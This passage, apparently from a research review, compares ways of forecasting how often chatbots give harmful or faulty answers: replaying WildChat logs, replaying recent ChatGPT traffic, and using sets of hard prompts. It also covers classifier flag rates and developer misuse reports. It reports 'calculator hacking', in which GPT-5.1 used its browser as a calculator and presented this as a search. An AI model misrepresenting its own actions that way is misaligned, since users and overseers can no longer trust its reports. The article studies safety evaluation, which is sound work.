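Finally, the researchers compared the rate of each kind of bad output predicted from WildChat with its rate in real ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were within roughly a factor of three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). If the predicted rate was 10 bad answers per 100,000, the real rate would usually be between 1 and 110 per 100,000.

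That is a wide range, but the rates themselves spanned four orders of magnitude, so the predictions distinguished common failures from rare ones. They also gave some indication of which model would be worse. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately for each kind of failure, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 means the same order.

The old WildChat prompts also revealed a fault that didn't exist when people wrote them. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It did this about as often on WildChat prompts as in production. Nobody in 2023 was trying to trigger this behavior, so ordinary questions must have been enough to produce it.

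In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out a task over many steps, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11, a few very large misses probably account for much of that difference. The weaker predictions for agentic work are unsurprising, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

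### The same failure rate can come from different requests

The test compares only how often models give bad answers, and quite different requests can produce the same rate.

Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 2% of plain harmful requests and 10% of reframed ones. Here are two imaginary sets of 100,000 messages:

| | Plain requests | Reframed requests | Bad answers to plain requests | Bad answers to reframed requests | All bad answers |
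|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old log | 1,500 | 200 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Today's traffic | 500 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The share of harmful requests that are reframed has risen from 12% to 44%, and the total number of harmful requests has almost halved, even though the old log predicts today's rate of bad answers exactly. If the prediction were off by a factor of three, the changes in requests could be even larger.

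Many of the 19 categories also have little to do with harmful requests. Some cover faults in the model's answer, such as invented facts or unstated uncertainty, which can occur even when the question is about gardening. Even the content categories include mental health and emotional reliance, where the user may be distressed rather than seeking something forbidden.

Sheahan and Carroll don't say whether their sample included the conversations that WildChat's makers had flagged as toxic. If they used the public version, the most obvious harmful requests were already gone. Good predictions from that version would be impressive, but they would be even weaker evidence of how people word those requests.

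The test supports using WildChat to estimate roughly how often a new chatbot will fail in ordinary conversation. Researchers would have to read today's requests to learn what share of the harmful ones are phrased plainly or placed inside a pasted template.

### Ordinary traffic predicts failures better than hard prompts

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used the same method with OpenAI's own recent ChatGPT conversations. Before a new model is released, they cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. The rate of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation.

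Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on WildChat. Using conversations from an earlier release seems to have made little difference. When the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's users instead of its own, no rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. However, those conversations were months old rather than years old.

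Williams and colleagues also compared replayed traffic with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had answered them badly. They tested how well each method predicted whether nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with each of three model releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed traffic correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

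| Type of content | Large changes | Replayed traffic right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extremism | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other sexual content | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model gave a bad answer to any of the hard prompts about extremism, so they couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, replayed traffic would score 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, replayed traffic scored 20 and the hard prompts scored 16.

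For violent wrongdoing, a team relying on the hard prompts would twice have expected more failures when ordinary users were encountering fewer. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on those prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such failures in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The same thing happened on a smaller scale between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Replayed traffic also has weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, its estimates of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2. It underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the live system closely enough. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic.

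A safety test made only of attacks can show whether a model resists those attacks, but these results suggest that a change in its score may have little to do with what most users will experience. That's especially likely if most harmful requests are plain, as they seem to have been in 2023 and 2024. The evidence is indirect, because the Challenging Prompts were past failures of any kind, not just jailbreaks. A set of pasted templates would presumably resemble ordinary traffic even less. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that error rates on its hard prompts don't represent average traffic.

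Deliberate attacks are still needed to test for rare and serious harms. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but someone looking for it might find it in an afternoon.

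### What developers publish about their own traffic

No major developer appears to have published a count of jailbreak attempts in its production traffic for 2025 or 2026, or a breakdown of harmful requests by wording. The published figures describe bad answers, classifier flags or individual cases.

Williams and colleagues report that disallowed sexual content was the most common of nine content categories in GPT-5.4's production traffic, at 110 per 100,000 replies. Harassment followed at 63, hate at 39, and help with non-violent wrongdoing was at 11. If no reply fell into two categories, sexual content of all kinds made up about 45% of the total, compared with 88.5% of toxic user turns in WildChat. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the WildChat figure covers users' requests and the OpenAI figure covers answers that broke OpenAI's rules. If a model refused most erotic requests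 but missed subtle harassment, sexual content would make up a smaller share of its rule-breaking answers even if users' requests hadn't changed.

The production figures also leave out some of the people most likely to hide what they're doing. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which someone planning to ask for something forbidden could easily choose, as well as business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from software that connects directly to the models.

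Gupta and colleagues note that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use their chatbots don't mention erotic content, despite plenty of other evidence that people ask for it. They suspect that the companies may have included it in a broader category such as content creation. Public logs are useful partly because researchers can read the requests that a company might prefer not to discuss.

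*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest safety classifiers flagged 0.05% of its production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. The system is meant to detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its flags include false alarms. The rate fell because the classifiers improved, so the drop doesn't show whether users made fewer attempts.

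Individual cases give more detail but no rates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers espionage, fraud, surveillance and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. In most of the hacking operations, the attackers used groups of AI agents to carry out the work instead of asking a chatbot questions. In one espionage campaign, the human operator stepped in mainly to edit the reusable instructions that the agents followed. Researchers can't use WildChat or the LMSYS log to study how people word instructions like those, because both record conversations with chatbots, not the setup of automated systems.
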